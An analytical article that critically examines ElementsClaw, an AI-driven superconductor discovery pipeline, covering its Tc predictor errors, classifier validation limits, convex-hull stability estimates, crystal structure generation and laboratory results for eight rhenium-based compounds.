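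|---|---|---|
| MoN, one of three structures | 33.8 | 5 |
| CaC₆ | 23.8 | 11.5 |
| SrC₆ | 21.3 | 1.6 |
| NbN | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| Nb₃Al | 11.5 | 18.5 |
| BaH₁₂ | 6.6 | 20 |
| LaBe₁₃ | 5.2 | 0.6 |

CaC₆ and SrC₆ illustrate the problem. Both consist of carbon sheets with metal atoms between them. Elements-T predicts a similar Tc for the two, but in the laboratory the Tc of CaC₆ is seven times that of SrC₆.

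Li and colleagues publish the predicted and measured temperatures for all 66 recovered compounds, using the midpoint where the literature gives a range. The average error is 5.2 K, about five times the 0.98 K error against calculated values. Guessing 6.7 K, the average measured value, for every compound would have given a smaller average error of 3.5 K. That guess relies on already knowing the measured average, but the comparison shows that the individual predictions carry little information.

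Elements-T overestimated 50 of the 66 temperatures, and its average prediction was 10.0 K. The overestimates are partly due to the 4 K threshold, which favors compounds with inflated predictions. Calculated temperatures may also tend to be too high. When Iorsh and colleagues compared theoretical and published experimental values for 200 materials, the experimental value was higher for only 20.

The overestimates helped in one way, because 21 of the 66 compounds have a measured Tc below 4 K and a perfectly accurate predictor with the same threshold would have rejected them.

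Elements-T is weak even at ranking the 66 confirmed superconductors by Tc. The half with the higher predictions has an average measured Tc of 7.8 K, and the other half averages 5.5 K. None of the 11 crystals with predictions above 15 K has a measured Tc above 14 K. The four with measured values of 15 K or more (BaH₁₂, Nb₃Al, AlV₂N and V₃Ga) all had predictions below 12 K. So Elements-T is better at picking out crystals that may superconduct than at finding those with the highest Tc. This matters for the list of 68,000 candidates because a user looking for a high Tc would naturally start with the highest predictions.

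The published temperatures could help correct these errors, but ElementsClaw uses the papers to train only a yes-or-no classifier. *Large Language Models for Superconductor Discovery* (2025) takes a more direct approach, using language models to extract data from papers and then fine-tuning other language models to predict Tc. The best of the fine-tuned models reached an R² of about 0.84, comparable to that of models built on hand-chosen features. The 158 measured temperatures that ElementsClaw collected are too few to train a large network from scratch, but they may be enough to reduce Elements-T's tendency to overestimate Tc.

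## Learning from the literature which crystals superconduct

The team used the 158 superconductors and 385 non-superconductors from the literature search as examples for a classifier, Elements-C. It scored very well on the crystals held back for validation, and the agent then used it to pick compounds for the laboratory and to compile the list of 68,000 candidates. But the validation set was small and unlike most of the crystals in the large search, so the score doesn't reliably indicate how many of the 68,000 superconduct.

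### From 543 crystals to 3,164 entries

A set of 543 examples is small for a network with a billion parameters, so Li and colleagues enlarged it by keeping every distinct structure reported for each crystal in the literature. Two laboratories that measure the same compound usually publish slightly different cell edges or atomic positions, because their samples and instruments differ. The enlarged set has about seven structures for each superconductor and five for each non-superconductor.

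| | Superconductors | Non-superconductors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original crystals | 158 | 385 | 543 |
| All entries | 1,138 | 2,026 | 3,164 |
| Training entries | 983 | 1,865 | 2,848 |
| Validation entries | 155 | 161 | 316 |

The extra entries can teach the network to ignore small differences between measurements, but they add no new compounds.

A simple random split could have put near-copies of one compound in both sets, and the network could have scored well by recognizing them. The team therefore divided the original structures about nine to one and kept all the variants of a structure on the same side.

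This precaution excludes copies but not closely related compounds. The 66 recovered superconductors include eight with the A15 structure, a cubic arrangement with three atoms of one element for each atom of another: Nb₃Al, Nb₃Si, Nb₃Be, V₃Ga, V₃Al, V₃Pb, Cr₃Os and Mo₃Se. A network trained on V₃Ga can assess V₃Al more easily than a compound of an unfamiliar type.

### How the team trained the classifier

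For each entry, the training program calculates a penalty called binary cross-entropy from the confidence *p*:

- −ln(*p*) if the crystal is a superconductor
- −ln(1 − *p*) if it is not

A prediction made with a confidence of 0.986 has a loss of 0.014 if it is right and 4.27 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes carry a large penalty. The team ran 20 passes through the data in batches of 64, adjusting the parameters about 900 times.

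The network has about 350,000 parameters for every training entry, so it could memorize the entries. To guard against this, Li and colleagues kept the version with the lowest penalty on the validation entries.

### The validation result

| | Superconductors | Non-superconductors |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as superconducting | 153 | 7 |
| Classified as non-superconducting | 2 | 154 |

The precision is 95.6%, the recall 98.7% and the false-positive rate 4.3%. The AUC is 0.996, which means that the superconductor has the lower score in about 100 of the 24,955 possible pairs of one superconducting and one non-superconducting entry.

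This is far better than Elements-T did on the same kind of crystal. Only 29% of the labelled crystals with a predicted Tc above 4 K were superconductors. If Elements-C had the same error rates on that mixture as in validation, about 90% of the crystals it accepted would be superconductors. Li and colleagues go further and call Elements-C "a highly reliable and comprehensive filter".

The 316 entries are variants of only about 54 crystals. If the split kept the original proportions, about 16 of these were superconductors and 38 were not. The seven false positives could all be variants of one compound, which would make the false-positive rate per compound 3%, or they could come from seven different compounds, which would make it 18%. Even the 3% would be uncertain, because one error in 38 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The team could show how many compounds the false positives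 came from by reporting the results per compound.

The same 54 crystals were also used to choose which version of the network to keep, which favours a version that happens to do well on them. The effect is probably modest, since 20 passes offer few versions to choose from, but there was no third set of crystals for a final test.

Every labelled crystal had already passed Elements-T's 4 K threshold, so the 98.7% recall covers only superconductors that passed this screen. It does not support the team's claim that the model identifies "nearly all genuine superconductors".

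Some of the seven false positives may be superconductors that nobody has cooled far enough, in which case the classifier is slightly better than the table shows.

Li and colleagues report no comparison between Elements-C and a simpler model. A network or a standard statistical method that used only the chemical formula might score nearly as well. The agent's map of the unsettled crystals gives some evidence for this. It placed the crystals by composition alone, yet Li and colleagues still found "a clear decision boundary" between those that Elements-C accepted and those it rejected. Much of what the classifier learned may therefore be which elements tend to occur in superconductors. Zirconium, for example, is in nine of the 66 recovered superconductors.

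### Are there insulators among the negatives?

Li and colleagues do not say whether the 385 negatives include insulators that the language model ruled out from the formula alone. The negatives probably include them, because the model's answer for these crystals is a form of "no" and the final sorting has no separate group for them.

Their number is harder to guess. The 4 K threshold should have excluded most of them, but one cluster on the map of unsettled crystals consists mainly of compounds with non-metals such as oxygen and nitrogen, so many such compounds clearly passed it.

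Insulators among the negative validation entries could make Elements-C's false-positive rate look lower than it is for metals. Suppose half of the 161 negative entries were insulators and Elements-C rejected them all. Its seven false positives would then come from about 80 entries for metals, a rate of nearly 9%, twice the published figure.

Checking this would take little work, since the language model's output already records whether each "no" is based on common sense or experiment. The first author's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists a dataset called Elements-data-all. If it includes those labels, anyone could recalculate the error rates without the insulators.

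### From 981 unsettled crystals to 53 candidates

Elements-C accepted 314 of the 981 unsettled crystals, or 32%. If its validation error rates also held here, the true share of superconductors would follow from

share accepted = (true share × recall) + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Setting the left side to 0.32 gives a true share of about 29%, the same as among the labelled crystals. That is surprisingly high for compounds without a clear published report. Either many of them are superconductors that nobody has tested at low enough temperatures, or the classifier makes more false positives on these crystals than it did in validation.

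The user's exclusion rules then cut the 314 crystals to 53. If the confidences of these 53 were true probabilities, about 46 would superconduct. No one has published a check of whether a confidence of 0.9 means a 90% chance of superconducting, and Zr₂VRe₃, which failed in the laboratory, had a confidence of 0.986.

Many of the compounds on the list are similar to one another. Five consist of a rare-earth metal and rhenium in a 1:2 ratio, such as TbRe₂. Another five have osmium in place of rhenium, and four are silicides such as YSi₂ and TbSi₂. An error that applied to a whole family would affect several candidates at once.

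The list also provides a small test of whether Elements-C learned about magnetism from the experimental labels. If it did, it should give low confidence to the 14 compounds that contain strongly magnetic rare-earth elements. Their average confidence is 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the other 39, and TbSi₂ has the fourth-highest confidence on the list. The comparison leaves out any magnetic compounds that Elements-C rejected, so it may have learned something about magnetism, but evidently not enough to exclude these 14.

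### Four formulas on both lists

The table compares the two entries for each of the four formulas that are both among the 53 candidates and among the recovered superconductors:

| Formula | Symmetry of the known superconductor | Its measured Tc (K) | Its predicted Tc (K) | Predicted Tc of the "new" candidate (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NbRu | P4/mmm | 4.7 | 10.19 | 9.34 |
| TaRu | P4/mmm | 2.8 | 8.13 | 6.69 |
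| TaBRu | Pbam | 4.0 | 6.75 | 7.92 |
| BW | Cmcm | 4.3 | 8.94 | 5.00 |

(Symbols such as P4/mmm are the standard names for crystal symmetries.)

The differing predictions suggest that the input structures differ, but both could be the same polymorph. The second entry could come from another laboratory that measured slightly different cell edge lengths.

The case for a separate polymorph is strongest for tungsten boride (BW), because its two predictions are far apart and it has known tetragonal and orthorhombic forms. Separate polymorphs are also plausible for NbRu and TaRu, because both alloys change structure as they cool. The evidence is weaker for TaBRu, though the closely related NbBRu has a different symmetry, Pmma. The list of 53 doesn't include symmetries, and adding them would show whether these are separate polymorphs.

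### How the list led to two chemical systems

The zirconium–vanadium–rhenium and hafnium–zirconium–rhenium systems follow closely from the 53 candidates. Of the agent's three top-ranked compounds, Zr₂VRe₃ belongs to the first system. The other two, Hf₂₁Re₂₅ and Zr₂₁Re₂₅, have the same proportions, and hafnium and zirconium are so alike chemically that they often replace each other in crystals. Mixing both with rhenium is therefore an obvious next step.

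When the agent surveyed the databases, it found four known superconductors in the hafnium–zirconium–rhenium system: HfRe₂, Hf₅Re₂₄, ZrRe₂ and Zr₅Re₂₄. A chemist who knew these compounds might well have looked for more in the same system. The known superconductors made finding another one more likely, so a success there is weaker evidence that Elements-C can find superconductors in unfamiliar chemistry.

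### The 68,000 candidates

For the large search, the agent checked the 2.4 million crystals against its usual two conditions, a predicted Tc above 4 K and a positive result from Elements-C. Li and colleagues report that about 68,000, or 2.8%, met both.

The team does not describe searching the literature for these crystals or applying the exclusion rules to the full list, so the list probably contains many known superconductors, along with compounds that are toxic or hard to make. A candidate that does superconduct may do so only at a very low temperature, because the "yes" labels used for Elements-C include compounds such as LaBe₁₃, which has a Tc of 0.6 K.

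Li and colleagues illustrate 49 of the candidates with the highest predicted Tc, leaving out compounds of hydrogen and boron. To choose a compound for laboratory testing, they looked for relatives of the rhenium compounds they had already made. They found Zr₃ScRe₈, ZrScRe₄, LuZrRe₄, ZrSc₃Re₈ and TmZrRe₄, all with a predicted Tc above 9 K. They chose Zr₃ScRe₈, which superconducts at 6.5 K. One success among close relatives of known superconductors is weak evidence about the other 67,999 candidates.

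### How many of them are real?

The answer depends on how common superconductors are among the crystals that reach the classifier. The table assumes that Elements-C keeps its validation error rates and sorts 10,000 crystals:

| True share of superconductors | Correctly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Precision | Real superconductors in a list of 68,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 430 | 19% | about 13,000 |
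| 5% | 494 | 413 | 54% | about 37,000 |
| 10% | 987 | 391 | 72% | about 49,000 |
| 29% | 2,863 | 309 | 90% | about 61,000 |

About half of the validation entries were superconductors, so the 95.6% precision measured there would not hold for a set in which superconductors are rarer. If 5% of the entries were superconductors, precision would be 54%, and it would fall to 27% if the false-positive rate were 14%, which the small validation set cannot rule out.

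Nobody knows what share of the 2.4 million crystals superconduct. Many of them exist only as calculations, so no laboratory could have tested them, and many failed tests go unpublished. The share also depends on how far the crystals are cooled, since some metals superconduct only at a small fraction of a kelvin.

The length of the list is a partial clue to how common superconductors are among the crystals Elements-C received, those with a predicted Tc above 4 K. If 1% of them superconduct, Elements-C would accept about 5%, so it would have needed 1.3 million to produce a list of 68,000. That is more than half of the whole collection, yet only 2.1% of the earlier pool of 72,000 crystals had such a prediction. Even if 5% superconduct, it would have needed about 750,000. So either superconductors make up more than 5% of the crystals with high predictions, or Elements-C produces many more false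 positives on this collection than it did in validation.

These explanations have opposite consequences. Suppose that 240,000 crystals, a tenth of the collection, passed the 4 K threshold:

- If the validation error rates hold, about 25% of those crystals superconduct, and the list is 89% correct.
- If only 5% of them superconduct, the false-positive rate must be about 25%, and the list is 17% correct.

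Li and colleagues do not report how many crystals passed the threshold. That number would replace the guess of 240,000, but telling the two cases apart would still take independent tests.

The large collection may have produced extra false positives. In the earlier pool, about 0.7% of the crystals would have met both conditions, roughly a quarter of the rate in the large collection. The large collection may contain more metals, which would account for the difference. But it also contains many computer-generated crystals, such as those from GNoME, while Elements-C was trained mainly on crystals that had been made and measured, and models usually make more errors on unfamiliar data.

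### What outsiders can check

DAMO Academy has put the complete list of candidates online, so others can check it. The simplest check is to count the known superconductors, magnetic elements and near-duplicate structures on the list. Researchers could also take known superconductors that played no part in training, confirm that their structures were among the 2.4 million, and count how many are missing from the list. This would measure the two tools' combined recall, which is still unknown.

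Measuring precision requires new tests on a random sample of candidates. Full calculations for 100 candidates would take about 200 machine-days at the speed reported for Zr₂VRe₃. They would show whether Elements-T reproduces the physics it learned, but would miss any failures that the standard calculation misses, as it did for that compound. Laboratory measurements would be better evidence. If chemists made 30 randomly chosen candidates and half superconducted, the true precision would probably be between 31% and 69%. Even this rough range would be a great improvement, although it would apply only to candidates that chemists can make.

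No outside group appears to have published such a test by early December 2026. The closest effort is Inácio (2026). *Generating is not discovering* proposes a public benchmark of superconductors that AI systems have suggested. It names eleven public lists of candidates but omits ElementsClaw's, and Inácio has not yet tested any of the eleven.

Inácio's method would not show whether most of the 68,000 crystals superconduct anyway. It calculates whether magnetic fluctuations could bind electron pairs and what form the pairing would take. For niobium and Nb₃Sn, both conventional superconductors, it correctly finds no such mechanism. It would probably return the same result for a good conventional candidate and for a metal that does not superconduct. It could still identify possible unconventional superconductors, at a cost of US$5–8 for a crystal with about five atoms in its cell.

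Inácio's paper is more useful here for its testing standards than for its physics. Inácio wrote down the expected answers before running the calculations and included a material that should fail. The method gave the expected class for all six known superconductors, but only after corrections prompted by earlier results, so Inácio calls the score "calibration accuracy, not blind-test accuracy". The validation result for Elements-C should carry a similar label, since the same crystals were also used to choose the model.

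Inácio also shows why searching databases cannot establish that a candidate is new. SrLa₂Cu₂O₆, one of the best structures from the crystal generator MatterGen, was missing from the reference databases, but its structure type was already in the literature. It superconducts only with calcium between its layers and after treatment in high-pressure oxygen. Some of the 68,000 candidates may also have precedents in the literature, and finding these would require the kind of search the agent ran on its first 1,524 crystals.

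## Estimating stability and generating new structures

ElementsClaw uses Elements-E to judge whether a crystal structure is stable, meaning that its atoms would stay in that arrangement, and Elements-G to propose structures for compounds missing from the databases. Elements-T and Elements-C can do neither, and both need a crystal structure as input.

### Formation energy and the convex hull

A compound's formation energy is its energy relative to its pure elements. It is negative if the elements release energy when they combine. *Climbing the ladder* (2025), a study of copper–lead apatites, points out that a stable compound must have a negative formation energy, but that a compound with negative formation energy can still be unstable because other compounds of the same elements may be more favourable.

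The convex hull takes these competitors into account. Take two invented metals, A and B, and plot formation energy against the share of B atoms:

1. Pure A and pure B both have a formation energy of zero, by definition.
2. The compound AB has a formation energy of −0.40 eV per atom. A straight line from A to AB gives the energies of all mixtures of the two.
3. The compound A₃B, which is one-quarter B, has a formation energy of −0.17 eV. At that composition the line is at −0.20 eV, so A₃B would release 0.03 eV per atom by splitting into AB and pure A.

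The lines that connect the stable phases form the hull, and unstable phases always lie above it, as the Materials Project explains in its documentation. The height of a compound above these lines is its energy above hull:

energy above hull = compound's formation energy − lowest formation energy of any mixture of other phases with the same overall composition

The result depends on which competitors are known. Suppose someone discovers A₂B, with a formation energy of −0.36 eV. At the composition of A₃B, the line from A to A₂B is at −0.27 eV, so A₃B now lies 0.10 eV above the hull, although its energy has not changed. Leaving a competitor out of the calculation can therefore make a compound look more stable than it is, but cannot make it look less stable.

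### How Elements-E estimates stability

The team made Elements-E by fine-tuning Elements on about 12 million DFT calculations. About 1.5 million come from MPtrj, which records atoms settling into place in Materials Project crystals. The rest come from sAlex, a subsample of the Alexandria database. OMat24, the main source of the pretraining data, was calculated with some different DFT settings, which shift the energies. Fine-tuning brings the predictions into line with the Materials Project's energies, which matters when a few hundredths of an electronvolt decide the result.

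The agent assesses a candidate in three steps:

1. Elements-E predicts the formation energy from the structure.
2. The agent looks up known phases that contain only the candidate's elements. For a compound of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium, these include hafnium–rhenium compounds and pure zirconium.
3. Pymatgen builds the hull and calculates the candidate's height above it.

Li and colleagues write that the competing phases in the second step come from their "filtered comprehensive superconductor dataset". If that dataset contains only superconductors, the hull lacks every competing phase that does not superconduct, and many candidates will look more stable than they are. However, the name may loosely describe a broader collection.

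It is also unclear whether Elements-E recalculates the energies of the competing phases. For another generative search, *Conditional Generative Models Enable Targeted Exploration of MAX Phase Design Space* (2026) used a single model for the candidates and all their competing phases, so errors that affect similar compounds in the same way partly cancel.

Li and colleagues do not report how accurate Elements-E's hull energies are. The public leaderboard Matbench Discovery would be a suitable test, because sAlex excludes all structures that overlap with the leaderboard's test set, WBM.

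A model can predict formation energies well and still predict stability poorly. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues, 2020) tested seven models on 85,014 compositions from the Materials Project. The models predicted formation energies well, but those that used only the chemical formula all did poorly on stability. The energy above hull is a small difference between larger numbers, so small errors in those numbers matter. An error of 0.05 eV in a formation energy of −0.50 eV is only 10%, but it is as large as the agent's margin for stability. Elements-E also uses the crystal structure and learned from far more data, so it should do better than those models, but measuring how much better would require a stability test.

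### Why the limits are 0 and 0.05 eV per atom

The agent requires a formation energy below zero and an energy above hull below 0.05 eV per atom. The first condition adds little to the second, since it rejects only compounds with formation energies between 0 and +0.05 eV per atom that would otherwise pass. The hull is never above zero, because the pure elements are always among the phases compared, so a compound less than 0.05 eV per atom above the hull must have a formation energy below +0.05 eV per atom.

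A hull limit of exactly zero would be too strict because predictions contain errors and chemists can make many compounds that lie slightly above the hull. Li and colleagues do not derive their limit of 0.05 eV, but thermal energy gives a sense of scale. *aflow++* (2022), which describes a software package for materials design, notes that compounds close to the hull may become stable at finite temperatures and equates room temperature with about 0.025 eV, half the agent's limit. Other searches are more lenient. The MAX phase study, for example, counts anything below 0.1 eV as metastable.

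### What the estimate leaves out

The hull in these calculations applies at absolute zero, but chemists make compounds at high temperatures. At those temperatures, the stable state has the lowest free energy, which is the energy minus temperature times entropy. Entropy measures how many arrangements are available to the atoms, including their vibrations and any random mixing of elements.

Random mixing can greatly affect stability. *Data-Driven Prediction of NaCl-Type Entropy-Stabilized Oxide Compositions from First-Principles and Supervised Learning* (2026) examines oxides in which five or more metals share the same sites. The entropy from this mixing lowers the oxides' free energy as they heat up, until at some temperature they reach the hull.

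The same effect is smaller with two metals but still comparable to the agent's limit. In HfZrRe₄, which the agent later selected, hafnium and zirconium could share a third of the sites in equal amounts. For ideal random mixing, the entropy per atom is

S = ⅓ × k × ln 2 ≈ 0.00002 eV per kelvin

where k is Boltzmann's constant. This lowers the free energy by 0.006 eV per atom at room temperature and by 0.04 eV at 2,000 K. A disordered crystal could therefore form in a furnace even if the ordered version lies almost 0.04 eV above the hull, and rapid cooling could preserve it. The agent's calculation ignores this contribution because Elements represents only ordered crystals.

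The estimate also doesn't show how to make a compound. *Machine learning, phase stability, and disorder with the Automatic Flow Framework* (2018) notes that the hull describes equilibrium and leaves out the kinetics of synthesis, meaning how fast atoms rearrange and which phases form first. Diamond lies above graphite in energy but lasts indefinitely because its atoms cannot easily rearrange. Conversely, a compound on the hull may never form if another phase crystallizes from the melt first.

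### Generating a crystal from noise

Elements-G is a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. For training, the program takes known crystals and gradually adds random noise to the atoms' positions and the shape of the cell. At each stage, an atom's position is

noisy position = √a × true position + (1 − √a) × centre of the starting cell + √(1 − a) × random shift

The number *a* falls from 1, when the crystal is intact, to 0, when none of the original position remains. The network learns to predict the noise, much as Elements did in pretraining.

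Generation runs in the opposite direction:

1. The program creates a random cell and scatters the required atoms around its centre.
2. The network predicts the noise in the atoms' positions. The program removes a little of it and adds a small new random shift.
3. The network makes a second prediction, for both the atoms and the cell, and the program removes some of that noise too.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps until the noise is gone.

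The team makes the average volume of the starting cell proportional to the number of atoms. With the usual random start, the cell's edges would average zero length and it would have almost no volume. Atoms would overlap, and each would have a huge number of neighbours within range.

Elements-G works in Cartesian coordinates, which are distances along three fixed perpendicular axes. Many crystal generators, including DiffCSP, whose method the team adapted, use fractional coordinates. These give an atom's position as a fraction of each cell edge, so an atom at 0.5 stays halfway along an edge even when the edge grows. Fractional coordinates make it easy to keep atoms inside the cell, but forces and distances depend on the actual positions. The team chose Cartesian coordinates because Elements had learned to remove noise in them during pretraining. Atoms may drift out of the cell during generation,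 and the program moves them back in at the end. This doesn't change the crystal physically, because its structure repeats in every direction.

### How often Elements-G finds the right structure

Li and colleagues tested the method on two sets of known crystals. MP-20 contains 45,231 crystals with at most 20 atoms per cell, and MPTS-52 contains 40,476 with up to 52. For each test crystal, the network generated a structure from its composition. The match rate is the share of test crystals whose generated structure matched the known one.

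| Method | Match rate, MP-20 (%) | Match rate, MPTS-52 (%) | Position error, MP-20 | Position error, MPTS-52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDVAE | 33.9 | 5.34 | 0.1045 | 0.2106 |
| DiffCSP | 51.49 | 12.19 | 0.0631 | 0.1786 |
| FlowMM | 61.39 | 17.54 | 0.0566 | 0.1726 |
| CrystalFlow | 62.02 | 22.71 | 0.071 | 0.1548 |
| CrysBFN | 64.35 | 20.52 | 0.0433 | 0.1038 |
| Elements | 66.4 | 24.95 | 0.0329 | 0.0908 |

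Elements has the highest match rate on both sets, about two percentage points above the next-best method. Its lead in position error is clearer on MP-20, where its error is 24% lower than CrysBFN's.

The criteria for a match are fairly loose. Cell edges may differ by up to 30%, angles by up to 10°, and atom positions by up to half the typical spacing. Most matches are much closer. The position error is calculated only for matched structures and is given as a fraction of the typical spacing. In a crystal with 15 cubic ångströms per atom, the spacing is about 2.5 Å, so the Elements error on MP-20 is less than 0.1 Å.

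Both test sets come from the Materials Project, so overlap with the pretraining data, which may have helped Elements on Matbench, could also help it here. Overlap is a bigger concern for this task because Elements was pretrained on stable crystals by removing noise from them. If the pretraining data included test crystals, the network had already been trained to recover those structures.

Even at face value, the results mean that a single attempt fails for a third of the small crystals and three-quarters of the crystals in MPTS-52. A wrong structure usually has a higher energy than the right one, so Elements-E may reject a stable compound. Generating several structures for each formula and keeping the lowest-energy one would reduce this risk. Li and colleagues do not say how many structures the agent generated per formula.

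### Searching the hafnium–zirconium–rhenium system

The team used Elements-G to explore compounds missing from the databases. The agent went through every composition HfₐZr_bRe_c in which a, b and c add up to 12. There are 55 such compositions that contain all three metals, or 91 if a, b or c can be zero. HfZrRe₄ appears among them as Hf₂Zr₂Re₈. At five minutes per structure, 91 structures would take under eight hours on one machine.

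The agent then removed the structures that failed its two stability limits and assessed the rest with Elements-T and Elements-C.

Li and colleagues also define a score that combines critical temperature and stability:

score = 0.5 × Tc − 0.25 × formation energy − 0.25 × energy above hull

The three quantities have different units and ranges, so the agent first rescales each one to run from 0 for the lowest value in the search to 1 for the highest. Lower energies are better, which is why they have minus signs. Here is the calculation for two invented compounds, X and Y:

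| | Range in the search | X | X rescaled | Y | Y rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tc (K) | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Formation energy (eV per atom) | −0.50 to 0 | −0.40 | 0.2 | −0.45 | 0.1 |
| Energy above hull (eV per atom) | 0 to 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

- X: 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.325
- Y: 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.25 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.375

Y has the higher score but fails the 0.05 eV limit, so the score cannot replace the stability filter. The score also depends on the highest and lowest values in the search. If one badly generated structure had an energy above hull of 2 eV, the rescaled energies of X and Y would shrink to 0.01 and 0.04, and stability would hardly affect their ranking.

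In the paper, the score appears only as the colouring on a triangular map of the compositions. Li and colleagues explain the selection by the limits and the two superconductivity tools, so it is unclear whether the score also influenced it.

The search selected HfZrRe₄, HfZr₃Re₈ and Hf₃ZrRe₈, all of which later superconducted in the laboratory. Each has two rhenium atoms for every atom of hafnium or zirconium, the same ratio as in HfRe₂ and ZrRe₂, two superconductors that the agent had already found in the databases. The three compounds are therefore intermediate compositions between known superconductors. Li and colleagues call HfZrRe₄ "de novo generated", which is accurate for its computer model, but its chemistry is a modest step from what was known.

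The 29 April version of the paper describes three of the team's six successful candidates as substitutional solid solutions. Li and colleagues do not name them there, but they are almost certainly these three. Elements-G can only produce ordered versions, in which each site holds either hafnium or zirconium. The two metals are so similar that their exact arrangement probably has little effect on the predicted energy or Tc.

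The agent rejected HfZrRe, which has equal amounts of the three metals, because its predicted energy above hull was more than 0.1 eV per atom. The team tried to make it anyway as a check, and it separated into different phases. This supports the estimate for one clearly unstable composition. A compound predicted at 0.06 eV per atom would have been a harder test of the limit.

### A different structure for Zr₄VRe₇

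In the zirconium–vanadium–rhenium system, the agent started from Zr₄VRe₇, which the GNoME database lists with an orthorhombic structure, whose cell is a rectangular box with three unequal edges. ElementsClaw predicted a hexagonal structure with lower energy, and X-ray measurements later agreed with it.

Both structures have the same composition, so they compete with the same phases on the hull. The lower-energy structure is therefore closer to the hull by the difference between their energies. Li and colleagues do not report that difference, so it is hard to judge how clear the choice was.

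The ElementsClaw paper presents the result as correcting an inconsistency in existing data. But the GNoME entry was a computer prediction, so ElementsClaw improved on another model's structure and did not overturn a measurement. The case still shows that Elements-G is useful for checking whether a listed structure is the best one before relying on its predicted Tc.

### Keeping the rhenium framework

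Zr₃ScRe₈ came from the later search of 2.4 million crystals, in which the team looked for compounds with the same hexagonal framework as its earlier ones. The rhenium atoms in this framework form a kagome pattern, and only the metals on the other sites differ between compounds.

Scandium suits this approach because its atoms are about the same size as zirconium's but have one fewer outer electron. In Zr₃ScRe₈, scandium replaces a quarter of the zirconium and none of the rhenium. The formula of Zr₄VRe₇ suggests that vanadium instead replaces one rhenium atom in eight. The four other relatives that the search found have two rhenium atoms for each atom of another metal, as Zr₃ScRe₈ does. The team chose Zr₃ScRe₈ because it had the highest predicted Tc among the zirconium–scandium–rhenium compounds.

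Li and colleagues call this method "site-selective substitution", but the structures were already in the collection, so the agent did not need Elements-G. They do not report an energy above hull for Zr₃ScRe₈. It may exceed the agent's limit even though it is in the collection, because some of the sources used a looser limit.

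## Laboratory tests of the selected compounds

Li and colleagues made eight compounds to test the agent's predictions. Six showed a superconducting transition, though the share of each sample that expelled a magnetic field ranged from 3% to 94%. The seventh, Zr₂VRe₃, showed no transition, despite a predicted critical temperature of 11 K. The eighth, HfZrRe, was a control that the agent had rejected as unstable.

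### How the team made and examined the samples

All eight compounds contain rhenium, which melts at about 3,190 °C, too hot for most furnaces, so the team used arc melting. They pressed mixed metal powders into 3-gram pellets and melted each one with an electric arc on a water-cooled copper plate, under argon to keep out oxygen. They flipped and remelted every ingot at least eight times to even out its composition.

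Metals can evaporate during this treatment. Scandium boils at about 2,840 °C, below the melting point of rhenium, so Zr₃ScRe₈ may contain less scandium than its formula indicates. For this compound, the team weighed out the metals in the exact proportions of the formula, and it does not describe a chemical analysis of the finished ingot.

To identify what had formed, the team used powder X-ray diffraction. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between its planes of atoms. In Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the entire pattern that a proposed structure would produce, then adjusts details such as the cell's dimensions until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. The usual measure of misfit is

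R_wp = √[ Σ w (observed − calculated)² / Σ w (observed)² ]

where the sums run over all the measured angles and *w* gives precise readings more weight. Li and colleagues report values of about 5 to 6%, which are good for a laboratory instrument. A value of 6% does not mean that the sample is 94% pure. Small amounts of another phase can hide in the background of a pattern that fits well.

X-rays also distinguish some elements better than others, because an atom scatters them roughly in proportion to its number of electrons. Zirconium has 40 and hafnium 72, so the pattern can show which of the two occupies a site. Rhenium has 75 and scatters X-rays about as strongly as hafnium, which makes the structure of Hf₂₁Re₂₅ harder to check.

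To measure electrical resistance, the team attached four thin copper wires to a polished slice of the ingot. In this standard arrangement, two wires carry the current and the other two measure the voltage, so the resistance of the contacts does not affect the result.

For magnetism, they packed powder into a small cylinder and measured how strongly it opposed an applied field. The result is a number called the volume susceptibility, which is −1 for a sample that expels the field completely. Its size gives the shielding fraction, the share of the sample's volume that expels the field. For HfZrRe₄, the raw reading was −2.00, which would mean an impossible 200%. Readings above 100% arise because the field lines bunch up around the sample and expose it to a stronger field than the one applied. The effect depends on the sample's shape, so the team corrected for it:

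corrected = observed / (1 − N × observed), with N = 1 / (1 + 1.6 × height / diameter)

The published figures for HfZrRe₄ imply an N of about 0.56, which corresponds to a cylinder about half as tall as it is wide. The corrected value is −2.00 / (1 + 0.56 × 2.00), or −0.94. The correction is large, but the conclusion does not depend on its exact size, because any N between 0.5 and 0.6 gives a shielding fraction between 91 and 100%.

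### The results for all eight samples

The table gives the transition temperatures from the magnetic measurements. The corrected shielding fractions for the six superconductors come from the supplement Li and colleagues published with the 29 April version.

| Compound | Why the team made it | Predicted Tc (K) | Measured Tc (K) | Shielding fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zr₃ScRe₈ | Relative of earlier samples, found among the 2.4 million crystals | above 9 | 6.5 | 92% |
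| HfZrRe₄ | Generated by Elements-G | above 4 | 5.9 | 94% |
| HfZr₃Re₈ | Generated by Elements-G | above 4 | 5.9 | 24% |
| Hf₃ZrRe₈ | Generated by Elements-G | above 4 | 5.7 | 24% |
| Zr₄VRe₇ | Database entry for which the agent predicted a different structure | not given | 3.5 | 57% |
| Hf₂₁Re₂₅ | Known compound whose superconductivity was unsettled | 6.91 | 2.5 | 3% |
| Zr₂VRe₃ | High predicted Tc | 11.07 | no bulk transition | 0.3% or 1% |
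| HfZrRe | Control, predicted to be unstable | not given | not given | not given |

The abstract reports four new superconductors, but a caption in the supplement reports six. The count of four excludes HfZr₃Re₈ and Hf₃ZrRe₈, probably because they are the same material as HfZrRe₄ with different proportions of hafnium and zirconium.

Six successes out of seven predicted superconductors is a high rate, but the seven were not independent trials. All except Hf₂₁Re₂₅ fit one pattern of 12 atoms, with four larger atoms (zirconium, hafnium or scandium) and eight smaller ones (rhenium, sometimes with vanadium). ZrRe₂, a known superconductor, also fits this pattern. The success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent would do with unrelated compounds.

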